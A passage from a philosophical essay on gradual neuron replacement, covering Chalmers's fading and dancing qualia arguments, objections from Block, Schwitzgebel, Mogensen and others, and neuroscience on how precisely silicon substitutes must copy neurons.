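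### Robot, Joe and the basketball game

The fading qualia argument is Chalmers's first argument for the principle, and it is directed against absent qualia. He gave it in 1995 and again in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). Its steps are these:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon system with exactly Chalmers's functional organisation, has no experience at all.
2. A series of systems leads from Chalmers to Robot. Each has slightly more silicon than the one before, and all of them share his organisation.
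3. Somewhere in the series, rich experience either disappears in one small step or fades through intermediate stages.
4. It does not disappear in one small step.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational, but wrong about nearly everything it is experiencing.
6. The laws of nature do not allow a system like that.
7. So Robot is conscious after all.

In the second system of the series, chips replace two neighbouring neurons, and an ordinary digital connection can join the two chips. Converters between digital signals and electrical or chemical ones are needed only where the chips meet living tissue. As chips replace more neurons, biochemical signalling continues only at the edge of the silicon region and outside it, and it disappears when no neurons are left.

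Chalmers objects that if experience disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron would eliminate a whole field of experience. Switching between that neuron and its chip would turn the experience on and off. One could also divide the replacement into smaller steps, until replacing a few molecules had the same effect. Tiny changes do have large effects in some physical systems, but Chalmers replies that in the fundamental laws we know, one magnitude always depends continuously on another. Intermediate causes would then produce intermediate effects, so any loss of experience would be gradual.

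To show what fading would involve, Chalmers imagines himself at a basketball game with shouting fans, bright red and yellow uniforms, and a throbbing headache. Joe, a system about halfway between Chalmers and Robot, is at the same game. Where Chalmers sees bright red, Joe perhaps sees a tepid pink, and shades that Chalmers can tell apart look alike to him. Joe hears the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a slight twinge. But he has the same functional organisation as Chalmers, so he exclaims over the colours and complains about the noise. If judging is a matter of function, he also sincerely judges that the colours are vivid.

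When experience fades in real life, as when we fall asleep, our abilities fade with it. A drowsy person is bad at telling colours apart and usually doesn't believe they are wide awake. Joe, by contrast, can still tell apart every wavelength that Chalmers can.

Searle's patient, who is silently horrified to hear his own voice, seems to offer a way out, since he isn't mistaken about his experience. He knows he is going blind but can't say so. Chalmers answers that the remaining neurons fire just as they would have during an ordinary eye test, so nothing in the brain corresponds to the new thought "I'm going blind" or to the horror. This seems right, unless thoughts can change with no relevant change in how the brain works. Searle's second outcome is then possible only if the patient, like Joe, doesn't notice anything wrong.

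Chalmers allows that consciousness might fade gradually as chips replace neurons, and he objects to what the halfway stage would be like. He does not assume that each step preserves consciousness. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents neuron replacement as an induction, in which one chip makes no difference to consciousness, so neither does the next, and so on to the last. This argument is easily confused with Chalmers's but is weaker, because the same reasoning would also prove that Parfit survives as Greta Garbo.

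### A switch between two circuits

Even if Robot must have some experience, it might see blue where Chalmers sees red. The fading qualia argument can't rule this out, because a system halfway between the two that saw purple would not be badly mistaken. It would still have vivid colour experiences, and as many as it claimed to have.

Chalmers's second argument, dancing qualia, is meant to exclude it. Take eleven systems from the series, with 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 100 per cent silicon, and call their experiences of the same apple E₀ to E₁₀. Let d measure how different two experiences are, counting a difference as 1 if a person could only just notice it. Then

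d(E₀, E₁₀) ≤ d(E₀, E₁) + d(E₁, E₂) + … + d(E₉, E₁₀).

If none of the ten steps made a noticeable difference, the experiences of red and blue could differ by at most ten unnoticeable differences added together. They differ by more than that, so at least one step makes a noticeable difference. The systems before and after that step share nine-tenths of their makeup but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, Chalmers supposes that he is one of these systems and sees red, and that Bill is the other and sees blue.

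Surgeons now build a silicon copy of the circuit in which Bill differs and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup. A switch lets his brain use either his own neurons or the silicon copy. When it uses the copy, he is physically almost the same as Bill, so he should see a blue apple. Each time someone throws the switch, the apple changes colour before his eyes. But his functional organisation is the same in both positions, so he doesn't flinch, lose his train of thought or judge that anything has happened. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that someone could pay full attention to such a change and be unable to notice it.

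He adds that if this could happen, it might be happening to us already, since the molecules in our neurons are always changing. We dismiss the idea because we assume we would notice, but anyone who accepts dancing qualia has given up that assumption.

Chalmers lists some gaps in the argument. It doesn't rule out very slight inversions, such as between two neighbouring shades of dark red, because the change could be made in ten steps, each too small to notice. It doesn't work if the switch swaps half the brain, because flipping the switch might then create a new person, who would have no earlier colour experience to compare. It also doesn't rule out that a system's history affects its experience, because a switch can change what a circuit is made of but not its owner's past. The argument therefore doesn't refute Dretske's view, though Chalmers thinks it implausible that the distant past would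 affect experience without leaving any mark on the brain.

*Let's Dance! The Equivocation in Chalmers' Dancing Qualia Argument* (van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima, 1998) makes a more damaging criticism by distinguishing a change of experience from an experience of change. The subject Bob's body and brain are called CarboBob when his own visual cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon cortex is connected. CarboBob's experience of the apple is red and SiliBob's is blue, so the experience changes when the switch moves, but it does not follow that either system experiences a change.

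Van Heuveln and colleagues argue that neither Bob nor SiliBob would notice the apple change colour. To notice that it had turned blue, SiliBob would have to remember it as red. But remembering a colour uses some of the same visual machinery as seeing one, and in SiliBob that machinery is silicon and produces blue, so he both sees and remembers a blue apple. Van Heuveln and colleagues also imagine a switch that destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly makes a new one of the other material. The new brain would be in the same physical state even if no earlier brain had existed, so it could hardly have access to what the earlier one experienced.

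Chalmers would agree that nobody notices anything, but it is less clear why this should be absurd. If consciousness and thought only have to match at each moment, they do, because SiliBob has a blue experience, a blue memory and no thought of a change. Chalmers needs them to match over time as well, so that a person whose colours change can tell. This is natural to believe about one person, and limiting the replacement to a tenth of the brain makes it natural to think of Bob as one person throughout. But van Heuveln and colleagues are right that this is an extra premise, and that phrases like "before my eyes" make it easy to miss. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers now considers fading qualia the stronger of the two arguments.

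### Whether Joe is in a position to know

The fading qualia argument depends heavily on the claim that no rational being could be as wrong as Joe. Chalmers supports this claim by arguing that conscious beings can generally judge their own experience correctly unless something is wrong with them. Known exceptions include Anton syndrome, in which people blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired and that they make up explanations for their mistakes, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone.

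Ned Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, argues that something is wrong with Joe. If Joe's experience has faded, his introspective processes are giving him false answers about almost everything, which looks like a serious defect. Chalmers says that Joe's processes work as well as Chalmers's own because he and Joe are functionally isomorphic. As Mogensen reports, Block objects that this begs the question. It assumes that health depends only on functional organisation, when the dispute is about whether something else could be missing.

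Block seems right about this. Chalmers is arguing by reductio, so his opponents are entitled to use the assumption that Joe's experience has faded, and given that assumption Joe's introspection has plainly failed. Mogensen thinks the argument can probably be repaired, since something bizarre is happening in Joe whether or not we call it a pathology. But a repaired version needs an explanation of why error is so unlikely in a brain that is half silicon, rather than relying on the word "pathology" for its conclusion.

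Schwitzgebel objects that nothing in the argument explains this. The objection grew out of his work with David Udell on a test that Susan Schneider proposes in *Artificial You* (2019). In this chip test, surgeons replace a part of your brain that supports some kind of conscious experience, such as part of your visual field, while you are awake. If you notice that something is missing and no redesign of the chip helps, that is a sign that the chip's material can't support consciousness. If you notice nothing missing, the material passes.

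A chip that perfectly copies the neurons' signals will pass the test whatever you experience, because your reports will stay the same. If you do report a change, the chip has sent different signals, possibly because of its design rather than its material. Udell and Schwitzgebel therefore argued in 2021 that the test can't reassure the people it is meant for, who worry that a silicon brain would say all the right things and feel nothing.

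In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), Schwitzgebel numbers the systems from 0 (Chalmers) to N (Robot). Anyone who needs the argument must doubt system N's reports of vivid experiences, since otherwise they would already believe it was conscious. They should have the same doubts about system N − 1, which differs by one neuron. Yet the argument requires them to trust the systems in the middle, including Joe. We could extend our trust in system 0 forwards or our distrust of system N backwards, and Schwitzgebel sees no good reason to prefer the first. Claiming that introspection can never be wrong doesn't help, because then it is an open question whether the systems in the middle are really introspecting.

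He also gives a simple model that predicts Joe's mistake. Suppose one part of the brain introspects by sending queries to other parts, and surgeons have replaced only the visual areas with chips. When the introspecting part sends a query about whether a red experience is occurring, the chips return the same signal the neurons would have returned, so the answer is yes. Similarly, a person with excellent eyesight would be wrong about the colour of a red tree if a device in front of it turned all the red light green. Introspection is surely messier than this, but any account on which it works through signals between brain regions will have the same consequence.

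Chalmers could answer that he is relying on the regularity that rational beings who have experiences can judge them correctly, not on Joe's testimony. But we have observed this regularity only in people with no chips in their brains. Whether it extends to Joe depends on whether chips make a difference to experience, which is the question the argument is supposed to settle.

The logic of the situation can be put in terms of probability. If steps 1 to 3 are right, then

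P(Robot has no experience) ≤ P(experience vanishes suddenly) + P(experience fades).

Chalmers shows that it is inconsistent to be 50 per cent confident that Robot has no experience while giving sudden loss and fading only 5 per cent each. He thinks someone with these views should become more confident that Robot is conscious, but they could just as consistently decide that they had underestimated the chance of fading, as in Joe's case. The argument will persuade people who already had a firmer opinion about introspection than about silicon. Schwitzgebel accepts Chalmers's conclusion for other reasons, but doubts that anyone neutral about silicon is entitled to a firmer opinion about introspection.

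*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a version of the story in which the patient is Giulio Tononi, the founder of integrated information theory. His theory implies that ordinary digital hardware has almost no consciousness, however clever its program. After all his neurons and their connections are replaced with digital ones, Tononi still insists that he is conscious. The experimenters then tell him that his brain is digital. He then seems to have to give up either his theory or his certainty that he is conscious, but his answer would be no better as evidence than any other isomorph's report.

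### Less experience, or no fact of the matter

Everyone so far has accepted that experience either vanishes suddenly or becomes pale and muffled. In *Quantity of Experience*, Nick Bostrom (2006) suggests that Joe's experience might instead be exactly like Chalmers's in quality, with the same bright red and the same throbbing headache, but that there might be less of it, just as there is less pain in the world when one person has a headache than when two people have the same headache. Joe would then describe the character of his experience correctly.

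Mogensen objects that this only postpones the problem. If the quality stays the same through the last step, however small the quantity becomes, Robot is conscious. If it stays the same until the last step and then disappears, a vivid experience has vanished suddenly. A defender of Bostrom could reply that if quantity falls in proportion to the neurons replaced, the last of n steps removes only 1/n of the original amount, so no magnitude changes abruptly. This would answer Chalmers's complaint about discontinuous laws. But it is hard to make sense of one person having an 86-billionth of a throbbing headache that is no milder than a whole one.

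Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in *Gradualism, Bifurcation and Fading Qualia*, defend sudden loss with an equation. Let H be how vivid someone's experience is, let L be a quantity that depends on how many neurons are active, and suppose that H changes at the rate

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

Setting this to zero gives the values at which H can settle. One is H = 0, and the others satisfy H² = (1 ± √(1 + 4L))/2, which has no real solution when L is below −1/4. At L = −1/4, a person can still have a vividness of about 0.71. If L falls any further, H can only settle at 0, and experience stops.

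Mogensen points out that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys such an equation. Besides, H still has to fall through every value between 0.71 and 0. The patient would therefore go through a period of faded experience without noticing, which sudden loss was supposed to avoid.

Mogensen proposes that for some systems in the series there is no fact about whether they are conscious. He begins with a biological theory on which an experience, such as that of the basketball game, is a certain pattern of activity in a brain, much as water is H₂O and not just any clear, drinkable liquid. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same because the organisation does, but it becomes doubtful whether it is still a pattern of brain activity. Similarly, if someone gradually replaced the metal in a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, it would at some point be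 unclear whether the statue was still a bronze of Aristotle, though it would never become a bronze of somebody else.

It is likewise indeterminate whether Joe has N, and so whether he has E. He determinately has no experience other than E, so he doesn't see a tepid pink. Either he sees the uniforms in their full brightness or he sees nothing, and it is indeterminate which.

Mogensen makes this precise with supervaluationism, a standard treatment of vagueness. On this view, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Suppose, for illustration, that we may draw the line for what counts as brain activity anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent silicon.

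| Silicon in the system | Share of acceptable lines on which it has N | "It has the experience E" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | All | True |
| 40% | Three-quarters | Neither true nor false |
| 50% | Half | Neither true nor false |
| 60% | A quarter | Neither true nor false |
| 80% | None | False |

Mogensen has added a third possibility to the right-hand side of the inequality above, in which neither of Chalmers's two options occurs. No experience becomes faint, because E is the only experience that any system in the series has. It is also not true of any particular system that it has E and the next one lacks it, because any such claim is false on nearly all the acceptable lines. Nor is anyone conscious and mistaken, since systems that determinately have E are right about it. Joe may wrongly assert that he is determinately conscious, but so does Robot, and Chalmers's regularity covers only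 conscious beings.

Supervaluationism still has the awkward consequence that some system is the last to have E, even though it is not true of any particular system that it is the last. This is because every acceptable way of drawing the line leaves a last system with E. Some philosophers go further and think that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't know. On their view, vivid experience vanishes at one particular step.

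Mogensen offers readers troubled by this a comparison with handwriting. Someone writes repeatedly in pencil that Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, pressing more lightly each time. The writing fades until it disappears, but for as long as there is a sentence at all, it describes the socks as bright yellow. An experience also represents things, and the physical state that carries it could decay in the same way while the uniforms went on looking bright red until the experience ended. Joe would be unlikely to notice the decay, because when we try to attend to an experience, we mostly attend to what it represents. This makes sudden loss much less strange, though it requires a biological theorist to believe that one particular neuron marks the end of the brain.

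One problem with the proposal is that it allows borderline cases of consciousness, which Chalmers, Searle and Tye all find impossible to accept. If Joe's headache were such a case, a nurse deciding whether to give him a painkiller could not find out whether his head was throbbing or he felt nothing, because there would be no fact to find out. Parfit's claim that "Will that person be me?" can be an empty question is already hard to believe, and it seems even harder to believe that "Is he in agony?" can be one. Mogensen replies that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps from creatures that had none, and that a sharp first moment of consciousness seems incredible too. He adds that "brain activity" is obviously vague, so anyone who insists that consciousness can't be vague has come close to assuming that biological theories are false. This is a fair objection to the argument, but someone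 with a strong enough intuition about the headache may count that intuition as evidence against those theories.

The second problem arises when the surgeons replace neurons less evenly. Suppose they replace all the neurons that carry visual information and no others. A biological theorist would naturally say that Joe still hears the crowd and feels his headache but sees nothing. He would then be conscious and blind without knowing he was blind, and Chalmers's argument would apply again.

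To avoid this, Mogensen needs what he calls neural holism. On this view, the activity that carries sound or pain is conscious only as part of a brain-wide pattern that ties together everything the person is experiencing. If it is indeterminate whether the whole pattern still counts as brain activity, it is indeterminate whether Joe has any of the experience. So chips in the visual areas can make it indeterminate whether his head hurts, even though the neurons that carry the pain are untouched and firing as usual. Ordinary brain damage that impairs vision doesn't have this effect, because the remaining pattern is entirely neural and leaves out visual information, whereas in Joe the chips still carry that information. When introducing an earlier version of the paper, Mogensen called the need for this assumption the greatest weakness of his response.

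He has some support for neural holism. Tim Bayne and Chalmers himself have argued that the parts of a person's total experience are conscious because they belong to the whole, which would explain why what we see and hear at one moment forms a single experience. Combined with the biological theory, this view implies neural holism, so Chalmers is badly placed to reject it. Others can reject it by appealing to Victor Lamme's theory, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for a visual experience. But that activity may never reach the systems we use for introspection and report. If Lamme is right, healthy people can have experiences they are unable to report, which makes Joe's errors look less extraordinary.

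Mogensen concludes that the argument faces a problem either way, though he allows that someone might reject holism for reasons that don't bear on introspection. He shows that a biological naturalist can describe every system in the series coherently without making anyone massively mistaken. He does not show that Robot lacks experience or that experience is a pattern in living tissue. His proposal is most attractive to people who already believed in borderline consciousness. Others may find it easier to accept that Joe is confused, in which case Block's way of resisting the argument is simpler.

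### Running the replacement backwards

Gao's *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026) reverses the cases discussed so far, which start with a human being, and considers a silicon system whose parts are gradually replaced by biological neurons. Gao uses this case to argue against optimism about mind uploading, the hope that people could move from a brain to a computer and still exist and be conscious. Many optimists regard gradual replacement as the safest method. Gao argues that the reverse case exposes tensions in this view, and that preserving functional organisation does not give optimists the guarantee they want.

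For consciousness, reversing the order of replacement changes less than one might expect, because the systems between Robot and Chalmers are the same in both directions. Joe is still half neurons and half silicon, with the same organisation, watching the same basketball game. If experience depends only on a system's present state, he has the same experience, if any, in both series. A critic of functionalism can object that in the reverse series experience appears in a system that had none, although its organisation never changed. This objection assumes that Robot had no experience to begin with, whereas a functionalist will say that Robot was conscious all along and that the neurons added nothing. The critic also faces a reversed version of Chalmers's dilemma, since experience must either appear suddenly when one neuron is added or brighten gradually in a system that has been reporting vivid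 colours from the start.

The usual series begins with a person whom everybody agrees is conscious, so we can ask whether the operation preserves consciousness, whereas the reverse series begins with a system whose consciousness is in dispute, and the two sides agree only at the last stage, when the brain is all neurons. The usual story may therefore owe part of its appeal to its starting point. We picture an ordinary person at a basketball game and stay confident that they are conscious through each small step. If we start with Robot, we can just as easily keep our doubts, as Schwitzgebel said we might.

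A second asymmetry concerns survival. Suppose that Robot has no experience and is nobody. Then the person at the end of the reverse series came into existence during the operation and did not survive it from the start. In the usual direction, a person existed at the start and may or may not have survived. Whether the operation creates a person or possibly preserves one therefore depends on the order of events, as a view like McMahan's would lead us to expect.

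## How much of a neuron a substitute must copy

Every system in the series is supposed to contain chips that do exactly what neurons do. Chalmers left the details open, asking only that each chip have the right input/output function. Block, replying to Tye, accepted this for the sake of argument, but said it might be difficult or impossible to reproduce everything neurons do to one another in real time and in so small a space (quoted in Godfrey-Smith 2023, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*). An engineer building such a chip would need a list of everything it had to copy, and it is hard to say where that list should end.

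### What a neuron does besides fire

In the simplest description, a neuron is a switch. It adds up the signals that other cells send it across synapses, the junctions where one cell releases chemicals onto another, and fires an electrical spike if the total passes a threshold. Engineers have been copying this function for decades. *Duplicating the Brain* credits Mahowald and Douglas with a 1991 analogue circuit that had some of the functional characteristics of a neuron.

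The exact timing of a neuron's firing also matters. Bi and Poo (1998) stimulated rat neurons in a dish and found that a synapse grew stronger if the receiving cell fired within about 20 milliseconds after the input arrived, and weaker if it fired within about 20 milliseconds before. A chip that fired a few milliseconds early could therefore weaken a connection that the neuron would have strengthened. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, adds that one neuron can belong to several groups of cells, and that a small shift in timing can make its spike part of one group's activity instead of another's.

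Some of a neuron's effects bypass synapses. Nitric oxide is a gas that passes through cell membranes. Steinert and colleagues (2008) found that active neurons in the auditory brainstem of mice produced the gas, which changed the excitability of inactive neurons next to them. Gap junctions are pores that join two cells directly, and Block points out that many types of molecule can flow through them. Neurons also affect one another through the electric fields they create. When Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) applied weak fields to slices of rat cortex, the voltage across a neuron's membrane changed by less than half a millivolt, but the fields still strongly influenced when the cell fired, especially if they varied slowly.

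Cells also use their main fuel, ATP, as a signal. Neurons and their supporting cells, the glia, release it, and other cells respond. One of its breakdown products, adenosine, makes neurons less active, and caffeine keeps people awake by blocking adenosine's receptors. An engineer could not simply replace adenosine with a similar molecule such as guanosine. *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* notes that neurons have receptors for guanosine too, and that its effects only partly overlap with adenosine's.

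A neuron also changes itself with use. Cao counts these changes as part of its output because they alter its later responses. A chip that gave all the right responses at first but learned nothing from them would soon become a poor substitute. It is also unclear whether the whole cell is the right thing to replace. Single dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's input, can produce local spikes and release transmitter without much effect on the rest of the cell. Glia matter too, since in fruit flies the glial cells called astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

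Chalmers can add all of this to the specification. He says that if glia play a non-trivial role, they count as components and the surgeons will replace them too. The same goes for nitric oxide. Let c(x, t) be its concentration at place x and time t. Roughly,

∂c/∂t = D∇²c − kc + q,

where D measures how fast the gas spreads, k how fast it breaks down, and q how much the cells at that place are releasing. The gas typically travels a distance of about √(D/k). With D at 3,300 square microns per second, that is about 7 microns if half the gas disappears every hundredth of a second, and 70 microns if half disappears every second. In the first case it barely leaves the cell that made it, and in the second it reaches dozens of others. Published estimates of its lifetime in brain tissue vary at least this widely.

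A chip with living neighbours would have to release real nitric oxide. Two neighbouring chips could exchange the value of c instead, just as Chalmers lets them exchange digital signals in place of chemical ones. So the gas is a bigger obstacle to a half-silicon brain than to a wholly silicon one. The amount of computation remains an obstacle. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. A chip that tracked every molecule in a neuron could hardly keep up with the neurons around it, so its designers would have to decide what to leave out.

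### Similar to what degree

Cao thinks these details make it much less likely that anything but a brain could have a brain's organisation. The usual examples of multiple realisation have a single purpose, such as a corkscrew, which only has to remove corks and so can be made of steel or brass. In a brain, the same parts have evolved to do several jobs at once, and each extra job rules out more materials. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that creatures with different physical makeups could share psychological states. Cao regards this as an empirical claim that neuroscience has made less plausible.

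Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with changing his mind about this, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. Some process in the duplicate might take a millisecond longer, or a tenth of a millisecond, or two processes might be slightly less synchronised than before. He thinks the question of how many such differences a perfect duplicate could have is badly posed, because two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree. The same is true of their behaviour, since someone who lifts an arm twice will lift it a millimetre higher one time.

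He concludes that, in gradual replacement, each chip would slightly alter how the brain works and therefore how the patient behaves. The differences would accumulate, and experience might change a little at first and then a lot. Because a living brain would also change during a long operation, he compares what would happen if the surgeons replaced the neurons with what would happen if they left them alone.

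The claim that no duplicate is perfect is hard to dispute, but alone it does little to weaken functionalism, which does not require exact sameness. Pelczar defines mainstream functionalism so that systems with similar organisations have correspondingly similar mental properties. On that view, a chip that ran a millisecond late would change experience only slightly. Godfrey-Smith agrees, holding that an experience that lasts a millisecond longer is a different experience, even if nobody could tell, but this difference would not worry a patient. And if experience faded badly while behaviour changed only by milliseconds, the patient would still be wrong about nearly everything, as Joe was. The objection therefore depends largely on the second claim, that small differences build up into large ones.

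### The brain's own noise

Chalmers had already considered small differences in *The Conscious Mind*, when he answered a different objection. The objection was that brain processes seem to be continuous, whereas a computer rounds its numbers off, and in some systems a tiny rounding error eventually has large effects. He replies that beyond some level of precision, perhaps one part in 10¹⁰, random noise in the brain obscures any finer detail, so a simulation accurate to that level does as well as the brain itself can reliably do. The simulation may not do what the brain would have done on a given occasion, but it will do something the brain might have done if the noise had been slightly different.

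Suppose a neuron receives the same input a hundred times and fires after anything between 9 and 11 milliseconds. A chip that replaces it needs roughly the same spread of responses. A single response after 10.4 milliseconds is one the neuron could have given, but no neuron would fire after 10.9 milliseconds every time. Chalmers allows for this, saying that we can approximate the noise as well.

When Chalmers raised this passage at a talk in 2023, Godfrey-Smith answered that the passage compares single operations. Neurons change through their normal activity and don't respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way, so the rules a chip is supposed to follow keep changing. He thinks the effects compound over time, and he counts the role of noise as another functional difference between living and artificial systems.

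A simple calculation shows how a difference too small to matter once could matter later. Suppose that a neuron's timing varies randomly by about σ = 1 millisecond, and that its chip is also late by an average of b = 0.01 milliseconds. No one could detect the delay in a single spike. But if the errors add up over n spikes, the delay grows to nb, while the random part grows only to about σ√n. The two are equal when

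n = (σ/b)² = 10,000,

which at one spike per second takes less than three hours.

This assumes that nothing corrects the errors. Real neurons adjust their own ion channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target level, and a chip that copied this process could correct its errors too. Chalmers's reply therefore still works if the specification covers how a neuron changes as well as how it responds. That specification would be much longer, but Godfrey-Smith has not shown that it would be impossible to meet. The reply is also limited to cognitive capacities. Chalmers concludes that a close approximation is as good as the real thing for duplicating them, but noise in behaviour doesn't establish whether experience tolerates the same margin of error.

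### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Biologists can study how much precision a circuit needs to work. A reader commenting on the online essay *No software/hardware separation in the brain* objects that it isn't enough to show that some overlooked mechanism changes a few neurons' firing, because the brain may have enough redundancy to compute the same thing anyway. Some of the best evidence on this comes from a small cluster of neurons in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. These neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire in turn to move the muscles that filter food.

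Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a computer model of this circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, ranging from no connection to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed. They simulated all 5⁶ × 6⁴ = 20,250,000 combinations. They counted a model circuit as working if 15 features of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within the normal range they had measured in 99 lobsters.

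About 450,000 of the model circuits produced a normal rhythm. Some of these had almost the same rhythm even though the strengths of their synapses and membrane currents differed by a factor of three or more. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce a normal rhythm with suitable connections, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the range tested. The seventh, from the second group of cells to the third, was nearly always weak.

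This suggests that a neuron's exact properties often don't matter to the circuit's output, which would make a substitute easier to build. But the 450,000 circuits are only 2.2 per cent of the total, and they worked because of how their neurons and synapses were combined. Circuits with identical synapses produced quite different rhythms when the researchers changed the neurons. A substitute that works well in one lobster might therefore ruin the rhythm in another.

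In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szücs and colleagues questioned whether a database of models can show how real animals build their circuits. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) partly answered this question with living crab neurons in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*. They connected each neuron to the same simulated partner, so that the two inhibited each other, and tried 49 combinations of strengths for the synapses and an added membrane current. The living neurons' properties varied by a factor of two to seven within each cell type, but every type could produce similar rhythms at some settings.

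A substitute neuron must copy some properties more accurately than others. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, made 100 different working models of the pyloric circuit. They randomly altered either the 27 conductances inside the neurons, which determine how easily ions cross the membrane, or the 7 in the synapses. In all 100 models, smaller changes were enough to disrupt the rhythm when they were made inside the neurons. For this circuit at least, a map of the connections would leave out much of what a substitute must copy.

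Circuits that behave alike in ordinary conditions can also behave differently in extreme ones. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that the important parameters vary two- to sixfold between animals, and that extreme disturbances reveal the differences. *Thermal acclimation and habitat-dependent differences in temperature robustness of a crustacean motor circuit* describes crabs with almost indistinguishable rhythms whose circuits failed at different temperatures. Most circuits slowed down when cooled before one type of neuron dropped out of the rhythm, but they failed in many different ways when heated.

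Functional organisation includes how a system would behave in conditions it may never meet, so two crabs whose circuits fail at different temperatures are not functional isomorphs if those temperatures count. A specification therefore has to say which conditions the substitute must handle, as well as how precisely it must work. A chip in a human brain might keep firing normally through a fever that would have disturbed the neuron it replaced, or through a dose of the anaesthetic propofol. It is not obvious whether that would be a fault in the chip or an improvement.

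These studies support the view that a circuit can keep its function at one level of detail while its parts vary a great deal at a finer level. None of them measured experience. The cluster of cells that produces the pyloric rhythm has about 30 neurons and moves stomach muscles, and a normal rhythm is no evidence that the cluster feels anything.

### Electronic neurons in living circuits

In *Interacting biological and electronic neurons generate realistic oscillatory patterns*, Szücs and colleagues (2000) built an analogue electronic neuron that imitated the firing of lobster pyloric cells. They connected it to living neurons through an artificial synapse that carried signals in both directions. Adding the electronic neuron restored the normal rhythm in living networks that had lost it, whether the electronic neuron fired regularly or irregularly by itself.

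*Trends and Challenges in Neuroengineering* describes a later hybrid circuit in which Le Masson and colleagues connected living cells from the thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, to digital and analogue model neurons. Inhibitory feedback in this circuit could cut the cortex off from sensory input, as happens in sleep. *RTHybrid* describes free software for connecting simulated neurons to living ones, which its developers tested on shore crabs. *Living-Neuron-Based Autogenerator* reports a closed loop between an electronic neuron and cells in a slice of mouse hippocampus.

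These cases show that living neurons can work in a circuit with a silicon neuron that has no ion channels or metabolism. But the silicon neuron copies very little of a living one. It exchanges voltages and currents through an electrode, and releases no nitric oxide or adenosine. *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons* (Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues, 2017) reports that living and model neurons usually work on different scales of time and voltage, so experimenters have to rescale the signals between them in the limited time before the tissue dies.

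The experiments therefore succeed by a standard that the experimenters chose, such as whether the rhythm returned. Nobody checked whether every ion in the neighbouring cells moved as it would have beside a living neuron, and surely some didn't. Even Le Masson's hybrid, which imitated something that happens in sleep, was a few cells in a dish, and the experiment measured whether signals got through. The result would have been the same whether or not there was any experience for those signals to contribute to.

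### From one cortical cell to a memory prosthesis

A neuron in the human cortex does more complicated things than a lobster's pyloric cell. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tried to measure how complicated in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when a detailed computer model of a large rat cortical cell would spike in response to its inputs. The networks needed five to eight layers. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model cell, one hidden layer was enough. Much of the cell's complexity therefore came from these receptors and how they let its dendrites combine inputs.

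The size of the substitute a neuron needs depends heavily on what the substitute is made from, so it cannot be read from the number of layers alone. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the same model cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, where the earlier networks had used millions. Their design included slowly fading internal memories and processed inputs in two stages, a little as dendrites do. Both projects copied only the electrical output of a simulated cell, so even a perfect score would not show whether a substitute could reproduce the gases a neuron releases or how it changes over a year.

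Medical devices come closest to replacing part of a working brain. A cochlear implant uses about twenty electrodes to do the job of thousands of hair cells in the inner ear. Many users can follow a conversation, although voices often sound mechanical at first and music is difficult. The implant shows that crude input can support hearing, but because it leaves the brain itself in place, it doesn't show what else a brain that hears could be made of.

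The hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories, is a more ambitious target. Berger and colleagues (2011) recorded from two connected areas of it in rats and built a mathematical model that predicted firing in the second area from firing in the first. They then used a drug to block synaptic transmission, which made the rats worse at a memory task. When they delivered electrical pulses in the pattern the model predicted for successful trials, the rats regained much of their performance.

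Hampson and colleagues (2018), in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*, tried the method on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several others. Pulses based on each patient's own firing patterns improved short-term memory by 37 per cent and, in a later test, longer-term memory by 35 per cent.

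The device stimulated these patients' own hippocampi without replacing any neurons, and the cells still did whatever else they normally do in response to the pulses. The trial suggests that the pattern of spikes carries much of what matters for remembering pictures. The patients were conscious with or without the pulses, so their consciousness is no evidence that the model contributed to it.

Cao can accept all these successes. Her doubts are about copying the whole collection of functions that make up a mental life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about copying a narrow ability under restricted conditions, because that ability depends on far fewer properties. This distinction is reasonable, but it makes her view hard to test by building one device at a time, since each success will look narrow until someone replaces a large part of a brain.

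### Needing biology for what it does

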